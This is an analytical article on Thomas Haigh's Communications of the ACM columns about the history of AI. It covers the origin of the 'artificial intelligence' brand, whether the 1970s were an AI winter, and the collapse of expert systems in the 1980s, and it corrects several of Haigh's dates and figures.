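# Thomas Haigh's history of AI booms and busts in Communications of the ACM

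## The columns and their account of how AI began

Thomas Haigh is a historian at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee who trained first as a computer scientist, at Manchester University in the early 1990s, with an emphasis on artificial intelligence (AI). Between June 2023 and February 2025 he published five columns on the history of AI in *Communications of the ACM*, the magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computer scientists:

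- *Conjoined Twins* (June 2023), on how AI and computer science grew up together
- *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* (December 2023), on the 1960s and 1970s
- *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (February 2024), on the 1980s craze for expert systems, programs that apply rules drawn from interviews with human specialists
- *Between the Booms* (November 2024), on the 1990s and early 2000s
- *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now* (February 2025), on the present boom

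Haigh had planned only two columns, as he explains on his *AI History Project* page, and used the series to try out material for a short book. In his January 2025 announcement of the series, he called the book *Artificial Intelligence: The History of a Brand*. By September 2026, the working title on his home page was *The Brand That Wouldn't Die: A History of Artificial Intelligence*, and MIT Press was due to publish it in 2027.

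Haigh questions the common account of AI's history, in which the field boomed and collapsed twice. In that account, researchers promised thinking machines in the 1950s and 1960s, failed to deliver, and lost their funding in the 1970s. Expert systems revived the field in the 1980s, and then it collapsed again. Each slump is called an "AI winter", a long period in which work called AI attracts less funding and interest. Haigh quotes Wikipedia, which dates the winters to 1974–1980 and 1987–1993. He agrees that the second winter happened but denies that the first did.

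In symbolic AI, a programmer encodes facts as symbols and writes explicit rules of logic, and the program uses them to derive new statements. A neural network, which has no such rules, consists of simple simulated neurons. It learns as training strengthens some of the connections between them and weakens others, so researchers also call the approach connectionism. Much of the money for early AI came from the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA), a research arm of the US Defense Department. Haigh repeats a report that the agency spent more on AI in the 1960s than all other funders worldwide combined, and that most of the money went to MIT and Stanford.

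### When every computer was a thinking machine

Haigh begins ten years before AI had a name. In 1945 the mathematician John von Neumann wrote the report that first described the basic architecture of modern computers, and he used biological terms throughout. He called logic circuits "neurons", the main units "organs", and the store "memory", a word now so familiar that people no longer notice the metaphor. He was drawing on Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, who had argued that nerve cells work as on-off switches. If they were right, a brain differs from a telephone exchange only in complexity.

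Edmund Berkeley, a former insurance executive and an energetic early member of the ACM, took the idea of mechanical brains to the public in *Giant Brains: Or, Machines That Think* (1949). He defined a mechanical brain as anything that handled information, moved it from one part of itself to another, and had flexible control over the order of its operations. This definition was so broad that it included "Simon", a device readers could build at home from two light bulbs, some relays and two paper tape readers.

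The founders of AI had a much stricter standard for what counted as a thinking machine. In early 1956 Herbert Simon told his students that over Christmas he and Allen Newell had "invented a thinking machine". They had worked out on paper a program called the Logic Theorist, which proved theorems in logic. It searched a branching tree of possible steps for a path that formed a proof. The whole tree was far too large to search, so the program used heuristics (rules of thumb) to cut off branches that looked unpromising. Computers already existed, so Simon's boast implied that a computer running a payroll was not thinking, while one proving a theorem was. Haigh concludes that AI, despite its later reputation for overclaiming, began as a retreat from the idea that every digital computer was already thinking.

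This is the column's most original argument, but it rests on few examples. Berkeley is the only person Haigh quotes who plainly held that ordinary computers think. British cyberneticists called some of their laboratory devices brains, but those were simple learning mechanisms. Haigh notes that von Neumann avoided calling computers brains. Von Neumann spent his last working months arguing that nerve cells are not equivalent to switches because they mix analog and digital mechanisms. The older view certainly existed, but it is harder to tell how many people in computing shared it.

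### A name for a summer workshop

John McCarthy, then a new assistant professor at Dartmouth College, used the term "artificial intelligence" in a grant proposal dated 31 August 1955, *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955). Marvin Minsky of Harvard, Nathaniel Rochester of IBM and Claude Shannon of Bell Telephone Laboratories also signed it. They proposed that ten men spend two months working on the conjecture that a machine could simulate any feature of intelligence that had been described precisely enough. Their seven topics included language, abstraction, self-improvement, randomness in creative thought, and "neuron nets". Neural networks were therefore part of AI from the start, and Minsky had written his doctoral thesis on them.

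The Rockefeller Foundation paid about half of what the four requested. In *The Dartmouth Conference* (1987), McCarthy remembered asking for $15,000 and getting $7,500. Judith Hertog, in *Dartmouth Alumni Magazine*, puts the request at $14,000.

Haigh describes the new term as a brand invented to win funding for the workshop. McCarthy's own memories only half support him on the motive. McCarthy had been editing a volume of papers with Shannon, who insisted on the modest title *Automata Studies*. Many of the papers that came in struck McCarthy as pedestrian, so for the workshop he wanted a name that would "nail the flag to the mast". He wrote elsewhere, in a passage that Haigh himself quotes in the slides for a 2023 talk, *Artificial Intelligence: The History of a Brand*, that he also wanted to escape cybernetics, the study of self-steering in animals and machines. Otherwise he would have had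 to accept its leading figure, Norbert Wiener, as a guru or else argue with him. Both reasons concern colleagues more than funders. (McCarthy was writing some thirty years after the event, and warned that he had not looked at any documents.)

McCarthy's account of what the name did afterwards, though, strongly supports Haigh's. The workshop achieved little. Most people came for short, scattered visits, there was no real joint work, and nobody wrote a report. Yet when McCarthy and Minsky asked Jerome Wiesner at MIT for an artificial intelligence laboratory in 1958, he received them "enthusiastically rather than with a blank stare". Newell and Simon did not need the label to do the work. They had come to Dartmouth with one of the only two sets of results from working programs, and for some years they went on calling their research "complex information processing".

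### Twins

The "twins" of Haigh's title are AI and computer science. American universities founded their first computer science departments in the 1960s, when the new discipline had no graduates of its own to hire. Its first professors came from mathematics, electrical engineering and campus computer centers, and they assembled a curriculum from whatever craft knowledge had grown up around the machines, including compiler writing, numerical analysis and hardware design. AI was among the most prestigious parts of that curriculum.

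Haigh's best evidence for that prestige is the Turing Award, the ACM's highest honor. Four of the 11 men who won it in its first decade, from 1966, worked on AI: Minsky, McCarthy, Newell and Simon. No other area had as many winners. (Haigh writes "the first 10" in his December 2023 column, which looks like a slip, since Newell and Simon shared the 1975 award and counting both gives 11.) The next award for AI came 19 years after theirs.

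The same four men founded the three leading American laboratories. Newell and Simon built theirs at what became Carnegie Mellon University, where they also helped establish the computer science department in 1965. McCarthy and Minsky started the MIT group in 1958. McCarthy had moved to Stanford by 1962, and the project he set up there became the Stanford AI Lab in 1966, a year after Stanford created its computer science department. In 2023 these universities still had the three top-ranked computer science programs in the United States.

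Because so few people were in charge, their preferences determined what counted as AI. All four laureates had come to favor symbolic AI. Minsky, who had earlier worked on neural networks, wrote a book with Seymour Papert in 1969 on the limits of the perceptron, a simple network that Frank Rosenblatt had championed. Newell later described the field's history as a series of splits, including one in which the people working on brain-like "continuous" systems went into electrical engineering while the AI people went into computer science. Newell was on the winning side, but Haigh also cites an analysis of citations by the French researchers Dominique Cardon, Jean-Philippe Cointet and Antoine Mazières. They found that connectionist papers were more prominent into the early 1960s, but that researchers in the 1970s and 1980s cited them far less often than symbolic ones. Neural networks came back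 later, for many years under other names.

### The route-finding example

Haigh thinks that whether a piece of work counted as AI often depended on who did it and who paid for it. His clearest example is the problem of finding the shortest route across a map.

Edsger Dijkstra, a Dutch computer scientist with no interest in AI, published a method in 1959. The program keeps a list of places it can reach and the length of the best known road to each. At every step it takes the nearest place not yet dealt with, and extends the search from there. In 1968 Peter Hart, Nils Nilsson and Bertram Raphael, at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), needed a way for a robot called Shakey to plan its path, and they published an algorithm named A*. It runs in much the same way, except that it ranks each place n by

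f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

where g(n) is the length of the road so far and h(n) is an estimate of the distance still to go, such as the straight line to the goal. Suppose the goal lies 10 km to the east, and roads lead to one village 3 km west and another 4 km east. Dijkstra's method extends the western road first, because 3 is less than 4. A* scores the western village 3 + 13 = 16 and the eastern one 4 + 6 = 10, and so heads east. As long as h never overestimates, A* still finds the shortest route. Set h to zero everywhere and A* becomes Dijkstra's algorithm.

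A* went into the AI textbooks and its three inventors became well-known AI researchers, while Dijkstra's algorithm belonged to ordinary computer science. The example is slightly less clear-cut than Haigh suggests, because the extra term h in A* is a heuristic, and Newell and Simon had already used heuristics in the Logic Theorist. An AI researcher could fairly answer that A* was called AI because it used an idea from AI. Haigh's other examples help answer this objection. George Dantzig's linear programming, a standard way to optimize systems too complex to search in full, was never labeled AI. In the 1970s ARPA classed its speech recognition program as AI, while a group at IBM working on the same task with a different method did not think of its work as AI.

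Successful work also tended to lose the AI label. Axios' *Remembering an AI pioneer* (2019), an obituary of Nilsson, credits his work with helping lead to today's online maps, yet hardly anyone who asks a phone for directions thinks of the answer as AI. Haigh sees this as a consequence of the field's founding definition. If AI means getting computers to do what existing methods cannot, a task stops counting as AI once methods improve enough to handle it.

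### What early AI left behind

Early AI failed by its own stated aims. The Logic Theorist did startlingly well on textbook theorems, but its successor, the General Problem Solver, disappointed when Newell and Simon tried to apply the techniques to other kinds of problem. Haigh concludes that the field's largest contributions to computing were by-products. AI researchers built better tools because they wanted to run programs at the limits of what machines could do. He credits McCarthy with the programming language Lisp, garbage collection (automatically recovering memory a program no longer needs), and early advocacy of timesharing, which lets many people use one expensive computer interactively.

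Lisp's line of descent is well supported. McCarthy took the idea of list processing from Newell, Simon and Shaw, the programmer who worked with them, and wanted to combine it with Fortran, IBM's language for scientific calculation. He urged this on an IBM team writing a program to prove geometry theorems, an idea Minsky had during the Dartmouth summer. McCarthy later worked out how to define functions in terms of themselves, but Fortran did not support this, so he began Lisp in the fall of 1958.

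Timesharing is a more doubtful by-product of AI. In a recollection in the Computer History Museum's *John McCarthy*, McCarthy says he thought of it around the time he first encountered computers, perhaps in 1955, and was surprised that manufacturers were not already aiming at it. He also turned to AI full time in 1955, so the two interests may simply have begun at the same time. He might well have pushed for timesharing even if he had never written the Dartmouth proposal.

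### A brand and a discipline

Haigh says he does not mean "brand" as an accusation. In the slides for his 2023 talk, he grants that all disciplines are brands in a sense. AI differs in being unusually vague about which methods it covers and in having changed them so abruptly. The name let researchers present a small project with limited goals as a step toward a grand one, and it sold projects to funding agencies and degree programs to students. Haigh is less neutral in *Artificial Intelligence: The Brand That Wouldn’t Die*, the abstract of a talk at the IWM, a research institute in Vienna, where he calls the brand "overhyped" and its technologies a "rotating cast".

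Haigh acknowledges that AI was also an ordinary research field, with courses, journals, conferences and textbooks. He sat through the courses himself. On his project page he borrows the philosopher Thomas Kuhn's phrase "normal science", meaning routine work on problems within a framework that everyone in a field accepts, and writes that this routine and the talk of a revolution always ten years off "somehow coexisted". He addresses this by following the institutions and telling how AI and computer science developed together. "Somehow" doesn't explain how the two coexisted, but his own material provides much of the explanation. The promise attached to the name AI brought in money and students, which kept laboratories and courses going whether or not the promise came any nearer.

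Haigh recalls that his AI classes felt much like those on databases or operating systems, because every lab exercise was toy-sized. He realized only later that the database exercises were small versions of methods that worked on real problems, whereas the AI search techniques "would collapse if used in earnest".

Nilsson, the co-inventor of A*, told the same history as a single undertaking. In *Routes to the Summit* he compared human-level AI to an unclimbed mountain, with detours along the way. *The Quest for Artificial Intelligence* (2010) treats Bayesian networks (a way of reasoning with probabilities) and machine learning as part of the same quest as the older work, and its last chapter is called "The quest continues". His own career is some evidence for continuity. At SRI's Artificial Intelligence Center he worked on neural-network approaches to pattern recognition as well as on A* and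 Shakey, so the border that Newell described cannot have been as firm there as elsewhere.

Much of this disagreement is about what makes something one subject. Nilsson goes by the aim, while Haigh goes by the methods and asks whether later successes grew out of earlier ones. Haigh does not deny that the aim lasted, and calls AI "a discipline named after its unobtainable objective". But by his account, later successes in two of the field's favorite test cases did not grow out of earlier ones in the way the founders had hoped. Later theorem provers far outdid the Logic Theorist with different techniques that were not meant to mirror human thought, and chess programs came to beat grandmasters by methods that no human mind could plausibly use. In Nilsson's image of a mountain, both can count as abandoned routes. But then it is hard to think of any change of method that would count against a continuous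 quest, whereas it is at least clear what evidence would weaken Haigh's version.

The linguist Emily Bender takes the brand thesis further than Haigh does. In her encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) argues that the phrase was a marketing term even in the 1955 proposal and has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. Like Haigh, she also describes AI as a research field with its own conferences and journals. McCarthy's recollections are evidence that marketing was not the only motive for using the term in the proposal. Haigh's history is also less sweeping than hers about coherence, because for roughly two decades, from the 1960s to the 1980s, the field's leaders largely agreed that AI was about symbols, logic and search.

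## Whether the 1970s were an AI winter

In 1960 Herbert Simon predicted that machines would match the brain's problem-solving within ten years and be able to do any job in an organization within "much less than 25 years". He expected more of the workforce to become "mahouts and wheelbarrow pushers". By the early 1970s the ten years had passed and nothing of the kind had happened. Theorists were also learning why progress was so slow. Many of AI's central problems, in planning, game playing and reasoning, were NP-complete or harder, so nobody had a general method for solving them that stayed fast as the problems grew.

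People who believe in a first AI winter argue that funders in Britain and the United States lost patience after the field's promises failed. Haigh rejects this argument in his December 2023 column in *Communications of the ACM*, denying that the field shrank. He accepts that the promises failed, and in his next column, *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, he grants that AI faced prominent skeptics from the late 1960s onward.

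### Two critical reports

The first setback was in machine translation, which the US military and the CIA had funded in the hope of reading Russian documents quickly. In 1964 the sponsors appointed the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), seven scientists under John Pierce of Bell Laboratories. Its 1966 report found machine translation slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translators, and American funding ended. Haigh accepts this account. It shows that one report could end a line of research, but it is weak evidence for a winter of 1974–1980. The report came eight years before that period and affected a single application, in a decade that most histories treat as AI's golden age.

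The British report covered the whole field. The chairman of the Science Research Council, which funded university science, asked the Cambridge mathematician Sir James Lighthill for an independent review. *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, 1972) explains that the chairman wanted an outsider with wide experience of research across disciplines. Lighthill agreed to describe how AI looked to a lay person after two months of reading. He approved of industrial automation and of work that used computers to study the brain. He opposed uniting the two in a new science of machine intelligence, and he was especially critical of robotics. He also warned that methods that worked on toy problems would fail on real ones, because the number of possibilities to search multiplies at every step. McCarthy later replied, correctly, that AI researchers had known about this "combinatorial explosion" from the beginning,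 but knowing about it did not solve the problem.

Drawing on the historian Jon Agar's 2020 reinterpretation of the report, Haigh writes that the council commissioned it because it wanted grounds for withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh, the most important AI center in Britain. Haigh also takes from Agar the point that AI researchers were partly to blame. They had blurred categories to make vast promises out of narrow achievements, so a critic needed only to deny that a particular technique had anything to do with general intelligence.

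British AI research was damaged even if the council had made up its mind in advance, and "winter" seems a fair word for what happened there. Research continued at only a few universities, among them Edinburgh, Essex and Sussex, and did not revive on a large scale until the government's Alvey program began in 1983. Haigh offers no British figures that contradict this.

It is harder to show that Lighthill's report did much harm in America. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a history of US government support for computing, the report led the Defense Department to set up its own panel on AI, which included some of the field's major figures. Money then moved out of robotics, which hurt SRI because it had committed heavily to robots. But the same history cites Saul Amarel, an AI researcher who later ran DARPA's computing office, as saying that the report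 "didn't affect this country".

### What Congress did, and when

Haigh puts more weight on Congress. He writes that in 1973, amid Vietnam-era worries about military influence over universities, Congress barred ARPA from funding work not directly related to military needs. He links this to the agency's renaming as DARPA.

His dating looks wrong. Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, named after Senator Mike Mansfield, on 19 November 1969. As the National Research Council quotes it, the law forbade military funding for research without a "direct or apparent relationship to a specific military function". Nilsson also gives 1969. Congress repealed the provision a year later, according to Roland and Shiman (2002), in *Strategic Computing*, a history of DARPA's AI program of the 1980s, but the Defense Department had already changed its own policies and left the changes in place. Both histories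 date the new name to 1972. (Some accounts mention a second Mansfield amendment in 1973, and Haigh may have had that one in mind.)

Dating the American law to 1973 puts it in the same year as Lighthill's report and makes it look as if support fell in both countries at once. If the limits came in 1969, ARPA's managers had worked under them for about four years before the winter supposedly began. Two of those managers remembered the effect as mostly paperwork. Larry Roberts directed the agency's Information Processing Techniques Office (IPTO), which paid for AI. Nilsson (2009), in *Understanding Queries and Signals*, quotes him as saying, "I don't think I had to drop a project in our group". His office stressed possible applications over theory in its submissions to Congress. Cordell Green, who defended the AI budget under Roberts, recalled that the office supported more or less anything in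 AI that looked good.

Both men were describing how well they had protected the field, so they may have exaggerated. The National Research Council reaches much the same conclusion, though. Roberts gave AI its own budget line, which brought closer scrutiny, and researchers felt constrained. But funding for Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford "did not cease or even diminish much".

### DARPA under Heilmeier

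The better American evidence for a winter comes from 1975–1977, when George Heilmeier, an engineer from the electronics company RCA, directed DARPA. The leading laboratories had been used to spending the agency's money as they chose. Allen Newell recalled of ARPA's grants in the 1960s that "that was our money now to go do what we wanted with". Heilmeier asked six questions about every proposal, including what was new about it and how anyone would measure its success. By his account, a delegation of AI researchers told him that his job was to get the money to good people and not ask questions. He thought they wanted "a cashier's booth set up in the Pentagon". Roland and Shiman, who tell these stories, write that he cut basic research in AI and pushed the field toward practical uses, such as a simulated command center for the Navy.

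No continuous record of AI spending in the 1970s appears in either history. The figures they do give mostly cover something broader or narrower than AI:

| What the figure covers | What happened | Source |
|---|---|---|
| IPTO's whole budget | $9 million in 1962, $23 million in 1970 | National Research Council |
| IPTO's whole budget under Heilmeier | Stagnant, 1975–1977 | Roland and Shiman |
| Basic research as a share of IPTO's budget | About 60% at the start of the 1970s, about 40% later in the decade | Roland and Shiman |
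| DARPA's whole budget, after inflation | Fell steadily from 1970 to 1976 | Roland and Shiman |
| Defense Department money for mathematics and computer science | Two-decade low in 1975 | National Research Council |
| DARPA's speech understanding program | $3 million a year for five years from 1971, then no renewal | National Research Council |
| All federal AI research | $106 million in 1984, the first year in the series | National Research Council |

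If a budget stays flat while the share for basic research drops from 60% to 40%, basic research loses a third of its money, a serious cut for anyone doing open-ended work. Inflation would have made the loss worse. But the money went to applied computing projects, some of which were AI, so the table does not show that AI as a whole lost any money. The two histories also differ on the timing. According to the National Research Council, applied work already took more than half of IPTO's budget in the early 1970s, before Heilmeier arrived.

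Speech recognition is the clearest loss. Roberts started the program in 1971 against the advice of a committee chaired by Pierce, who had led ALPAC. He wanted a system that could handle 10,000 words spoken by anyone. His advisers, Newell among them, persuaded him to settle for 1,000 words, spoken in a quiet room by a limited number of people. In 1976 a Carnegie Mellon program, HARPY, at least came close to the target and may have beaten it. But nobody had agreed in advance exactly how to run the tests, and some DARPA managers judged the whole effort a failure. The agency dropped a planned second five-year phase and did not fund speech research on a large scale again until 1984.

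According to the National Research Council, the program ran its full five years, although a common version of this story says an angry DARPA canceled the contract in 1974, which would match the winter's usual starting date. Speech researchers still faced about eight lean years, roughly half of them within the supposed winter.

The best-known account of the winter comes from Hans Moravec, a roboticist who was then a graduate student at Stanford. He blamed his colleagues for promising DARPA too much, delivering much less, and then promising even more in the next proposal because they felt they could not promise less. He told the writer Daniel Crevier that people at DARPA had talked of teaching some researchers a lesson by cutting contracts of two million dollars a year "to almost nothing". An essay in *Technology's Stories* also draws on Moravec's memories of over-promising, and says ARPA began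 cutting AI funding at the start of the decade. Moravec is convincing about the mood and the escalating promises. His remark about the contracts is secondhand, and it fits poorly with the evidence that the three biggest university laboratories kept most of their money, at least under Roberts.

### Haigh's head count

In his column, Haigh addresses the question by looking at how many people were interested in AI. His main evidence is the membership of SIGART, the ACM special interest group on AI that enthusiasts founded in 1966. It had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969. By mid-1978, after what should have been the worst five years of the winter, it had 3,500.

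Doubling in four years is growth of about 19% a year. For the next five years the rate is

(3,500 / 1,241)^(1/5) − 1 ≈ 0.23

or about 23% a year, so the group grew faster after Lighthill's report than before it. General enthusiasm for computing does not explain this. The ACM as a whole grew by less than 50% between 1969 and 1978, which is under 5% a year. By the end of that period one ACM member in 11 belonged to SIGART.

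Haigh's other source is Google Ngram, which charts how often a phrase appears in a large collection of books. Use of "artificial intelligence" stalled for a few years in the mid-1960s, during the field's supposed golden age. It recovered by 1970 and then rose steadily through 1980, during the supposed winter, while use of "automata" and "cybernetics" declined sharply.

Haigh also cites Pamela McCorduck, author of the first major history of AI, who counted nearly 1,000 registrants at the field's international conference in 1977. In the slides for his 2023 talk, he adds that AI textbooks appeared in these years and AI entered the ordinary computer science curriculum. In 1979 the community was large enough to found its own society, the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). The chair of SIGART, the ACM's interest group for AI, explained that a national scientific organization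 needed more independence than the ACM allowed its interest groups.

Haigh argues that so many people remember a collapse in a growing field because ARPA had only ever given its big, informal contracts to a handful of places. A slowdown at DARPA hurt those places most, and their researchers and graduates were the people most likely to give keynote speeches and write memoirs. McCorduck's account of the 1977 conference supports his point about who the prominent speakers were. Of nine invited papers, three came from Simon and two of his former students, one from a student of one of those students, and one each from Minsky and McCarthy. The SIGART Bulletin described American AI as "a few highly visible sites", a larger number of small ones, and a scattering of people in other fields who thought AI might be useful to them. Most people at the small sites and in other fields had little DARPA money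 to lose.

### Counting people and counting money

Haigh's figures show that interest in AI did not fall in the 1970s, at least in America, which refutes half the case for a winter. The Ngram chart is the weaker of his two sources because it counts hostile mentions along with friendly ones, so a public argument about whether AI had failed would push the line up. Haigh notes that a series of books attacked AI's promises in this period. The SIGART membership numbers are more convincing, since few people pay dues to a group whose subject they think is finished. But joining cost far less than running a laboratory, and many members must have been curious outsiders.

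Neither source measures funding, which has always been the main basis for calling the period a winter. A field can gain members while its grants shrink, so the two sides' evidence is compatible. As a rough illustration, if DARPA's spending on AI had stayed flat while the number of people hoping for a share grew as fast as SIGART, the money per person would have fallen by almost two-thirds between 1973 and 1978. The actual drop was smaller, because many SIGART members never sought DARPA grants and the National Science Foundation, a civilian agency, took over funding for much of the basic research. Still, the exercise shows how researchers could feel badly short of money even as their field grew.

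*Boomtimes*, a chapter of Nilsson's (2009) history of the field, also supports Haigh on funding. Nilsson grants that the Mansfield Amendment and Lighthill's report made life difficult for basic research, but says the promise of applications kept up overall funding from government and industry. He calls the decade from about 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes", and half of that decade falls inside the winter. His account supports Haigh's conclusion but fits poorly with Haigh's theory about memoirs, because Nilsson worked at SRI, the elite laboratory that the retreat from robotics had hurt. Perhaps the elite laboratories mostly lost the freedom to spend as they liked, which Newell had described fondly, and people at some laboratories minded that more than people at others.

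AI slumped in Britain in the 1970s, while in the United States funding was scarce for particular specialties, including speech, robotics and open-ended basic research. It was also scarce for neural networks, which were already out of favor. Nobody has shown whether total American spending on AI fell. Haigh calls his two data sets a "first step". He suspects that course enrollments, publications and the number of researchers would also show steady growth, but he has not yet counted them. A year-by-year list of AI grants from DARPA and the National Science Foundation would do more to settle the question than any of these.

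### How the 1970s became a winter

The phrase "AI winter" first appeared in 1984, at a panel of the AAAI's annual meeting where researchers worried about what would follow the expert systems boom. In October 2014, Wikipedia's article *AI winter* described two of the speakers, Roger Schank and Marvin Minsky, as survivors of "the 'winter' of the 1970s". That wording is Wikipedia's, and it does not show that anyone on the panel used the word for the previous decade. The 2014 version is also an unreliable guide to the panel, because Wikipedia's editors have since replaced Minsky with John McDermott.

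Insiders knew by then that AI had its ups and downs. In the same year, Nilsson (1984) wrote in *The SRI Artificial Intelligence Center* that his laboratory had endured "twenty-five years of boom and bust in fashion". This suggests recurring trouble rather than a single bad decade. In 2002, Roland and Shiman discussed Heilmeier's cuts under the heading "AI Autumn".

Haigh thinks the story of a 1970s winter owes more to "online summaries than scholarly history". He seems right about the label and the tidy dates, though scholars had noticed the underlying trouble. *Building the Second Mind, 1961-1980*, a history of the field, has a chapter on Mansfield, Heilmeier and the crisis in research funding. Wikipedia, which Haigh singled out in 2023, now quotes his SIGART figures at length and says that the cuts affected only the major laboratories and the largest projects. But the article's opening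 still lists two major winters, the first from 1974 to 1980.

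## The expert systems collapse and the two decades after it

Haigh accepts that there was a second AI winter but describes a longer one than Wikipedia, which ends it in 1993. In his February 2024 column in *Communications of the ACM*, he calls it "a two-decade slump" that followed a government-funded bubble in expert systems.

Early AI researchers had looked for powerful general methods of reasoning. By the end of the 1970s many had concluded that a program also needed a great deal of knowledge, even to tell the verbs in a sentence from the nouns. Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford professor and former student of Herbert Simon, concentrated on the knowledge of specialists. His first system, Dendral, inferred the structure of chemical compounds, and a later one, Mycin, diagnosed blood infections. He claimed that a few hundred well-chosen rules could match the decisions of an accomplished professional.

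### Building XCON

Feigenbaum's group separated Mycin's rules from the inference engine, the part of the program that applied them. The engine looked for a rule whose conditions matched the facts of the case, applied it, added the result to the facts and repeated the process. With different rules, the same engine could work in another field. A "knowledge engineer" interviewed a specialist and turned the answers into if-then rules. The engineer then ran test cases, and when the program got one wrong, traced the chain of rules back to the error and asked the specialist what to change.

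The most famous commercial example was XCON, which John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon built for the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). DEC gave customers so much choice over the parts of their VAX computers that most orders were one of a kind, and its attempts to automate the planning of these orders with ordinary software had failed. XCON took an order, added any missing parts and drew diagrams for the technicians who assembled the machine. One of its rules was roughly that if the next circuit board connects terminals and a suitable slot is free, then XCON should check whether there is panel space for the board.

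McDermott writes in *The Formative Years* that he spent a few days at DEC, studied two manuals, and by April 1979 had a prototype of about 250 rules that could handle simple orders. For the next five months he showed its output to DEC's specialists and added rules to fix whatever they criticized. By September it had about 750 rules. He was surprised that special cases took twice as much knowledge as the basic task. Haigh writes that the initial release had 480 rules, but McDermott (1980), in *R1*, counts 772. Of these, 480 dealt with configuring computers, and the rest were general rules that the program needed to use them.

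Six specialists then checked XCON's work on 50 real orders and found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix. XCON did much worse in the factories, which showed that 50 orders had been far too small a test. Between May and December 1980, staff filed problem reports on about 40% of orders. The reports fell fairly evenly into five kinds, two of which (bad input and confusion by the person reporting) were not XCON's fault. Roughly one order in four (three-fifths of 40%) therefore had a problem caused by an error in XCON's rules or its list of parts.

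Expert systems also had a more basic weakness. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, observed that programs like Mycin concentrated on a single task, and that their rules often did not specify the limits of the knowledge they contained. Such a program could give a confident answer to a question outside those limits.

Still, DEC said that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year, while Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work* gives $25 million for XCON alone. Haigh, citing *Expert systems for configuration at Digital*, a retrospective by DEC's own team, says that DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems by 1989. If DEC's savings figure is right, the systems saved nearly $700,000 a year for each of those staff, so the upkeep was well worth paying for, but few other companies can have had a problem that was so valuable to solve.

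### Fear of Japan

Japan's Fifth Generation project, whose aims included computers that people could talk to in ordinary language, turned a promising business into a matter of national policy. Feigenbaum, who cofounded three companies in the field, warned that Japan would overtake the United States in computing as it had in televisions and motorcycles. He called for "a kind of space shuttle program for the knowledge systems of the future".

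In response, Britain started its Alvey program, Europe started a joint program called ESPRIT, and in 1983 DARPA launched the Strategic Computing Initiative. DARPA promised Congress direct military uses, with a self-driving vehicle as a test case. Its plan assumed that existing methods for expert systems, language and vision would be ready for large-scale use as soon as the hardware improved.

Haigh gives the wrong figures for Cyc, the most ambitious project of the period. Doug Lenat wanted to give a computer common sense by writing down the facts that nobody bothers to state. *CYC* (Lenat, 1995) gives the example that you can usually see people's noses but not their hearts, which isn't true during heart surgery. According to Haigh, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), a research consortium of American computer companies, gave Lenat over $500 million and a staff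 of 400 researchers.

Those are almost certainly the numbers for the whole consortium. Lenat put all the work on Cyc since 1984 at "a person-century", an average of about nine full-time people. Four hundred researchers would have done that much in three months. The National Academies' *The Government Role in Civilian Technology* (1992) puts MCC's entire budget at about $55 million a year, or $550 million over a decade. Cycorp, which took over the project, says $100 million went into Cyc in its first ten years. Even that figure is hard to reconcile with Lenat's person-century, since it would mean $1 million per person per year.

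Haigh also describes MCC as sponsored by the US government. According to Texas Monthly's *Is MCC Obsolete?*, private industry provided all of its funding in the early years, although Congress changed antitrust law to let the companies work together. Cyc therefore shows how far fear of Japan reached into business, but it is a poor example of public spending. Cyc also outlasted the boom. MCC spun it off in 1994, and MIT Technology Review's *Cycorp* (2005) reported that the company had about 54 people and earned half its revenue from government agencies.

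### The worst case, item by item

Drew McDermott of Yale chaired the 1984 panel where the phrase "AI winter" first appeared. (John McDermott, XCON's designer, was another of the speakers.) The transcript, by McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues (1985), in *The Dark Ages of AI*, has him setting out a worst case for five years ahead. He did not expect it, "nor even a milder version of it". Haigh writes that by the end of the decade it was happening "just as described", which is a little too strong:

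| Drew McDermott's worst case | What happened |
|---|---|
| Strategic Computing collapses because autonomous vehicles fail | DARPA dropped its vehicle at the end of 1987 and turned to high-performance computing. Its speech recognition work went well, and vehicle research it had funded at Carnegie Mellon proved useful later. |
| The Fifth Generation goes nowhere, and Japan's government gets out of computing | The threat to American companies "proved insubstantial", in the words of Texas Monthly. Haigh offers no evidence that Japan's government got out of computing. |
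| Every startup fails | The market collapsed, but Software Memories' *AI memories*, a former industry analyst's recollections, describes survivors. Intellicorp moved into object-oriented programming, and Aion lasted long enough to merge with another company. |
| Texas Instruments, Schlumberger and all other companies lose interest | AI groups inside companies lost their standing, though some carried on under other names. Haigh does not follow up the two companies. |
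| Nobody can get money for anything connected with AI | Grants became harder to get but did not stop. |
| Everybody renames their projects | Many people did. Rule-based automation, for example, became "business logic". |

The other panelists' predictions had mixed success. Ron Ohlander of DARPA expected a shakeout among companies but thought government funding would hold up or grow. B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State hoped for a gentler "AI dusk". John McDermott argued that disappointed customers would simply become better informed. Roger Schank came closest to explaining the collapse in advance. He said big companies were filling their AI groups with people who had read one AI book, and that when these groups disappointed them, the companies' presidents would complain to senior people at the Defense Department.

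John McDermott's answer to one question should have worried the audience more than the forecasts did. When someone asked for successful expert systems other than XCON, he listed several but could not say how much companies used them or how much money the systems saved.

### Why databases prospered

Haigh explains the collapse by comparing expert systems with relational databases, which hold information in linked tables. Both began as bold ideas that many people doubted. University and company laboratories built impressive prototypes of each, work on both won Turing Awards, and startups with university ties brought both to market. Database companies thrived, and Oracle became one of the most successful businesses in the world. Haigh argues that expert system companies failed to do the same because most customers could not develop the skills to use the products. Customers had bought the software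 to automate expertise, but they needed to hire new experts to maintain it, and a shortage had driven up those experts' wages.

The database business also had academic founders and bold claims, and it survived, which rules these out as explanations for the expert systems collapse. DEC's experience suggests that the skills expert systems required were not so hard to learn. Its maintenance programmers, some with almost no programming background, took about three months to become proficient in XCON's language.

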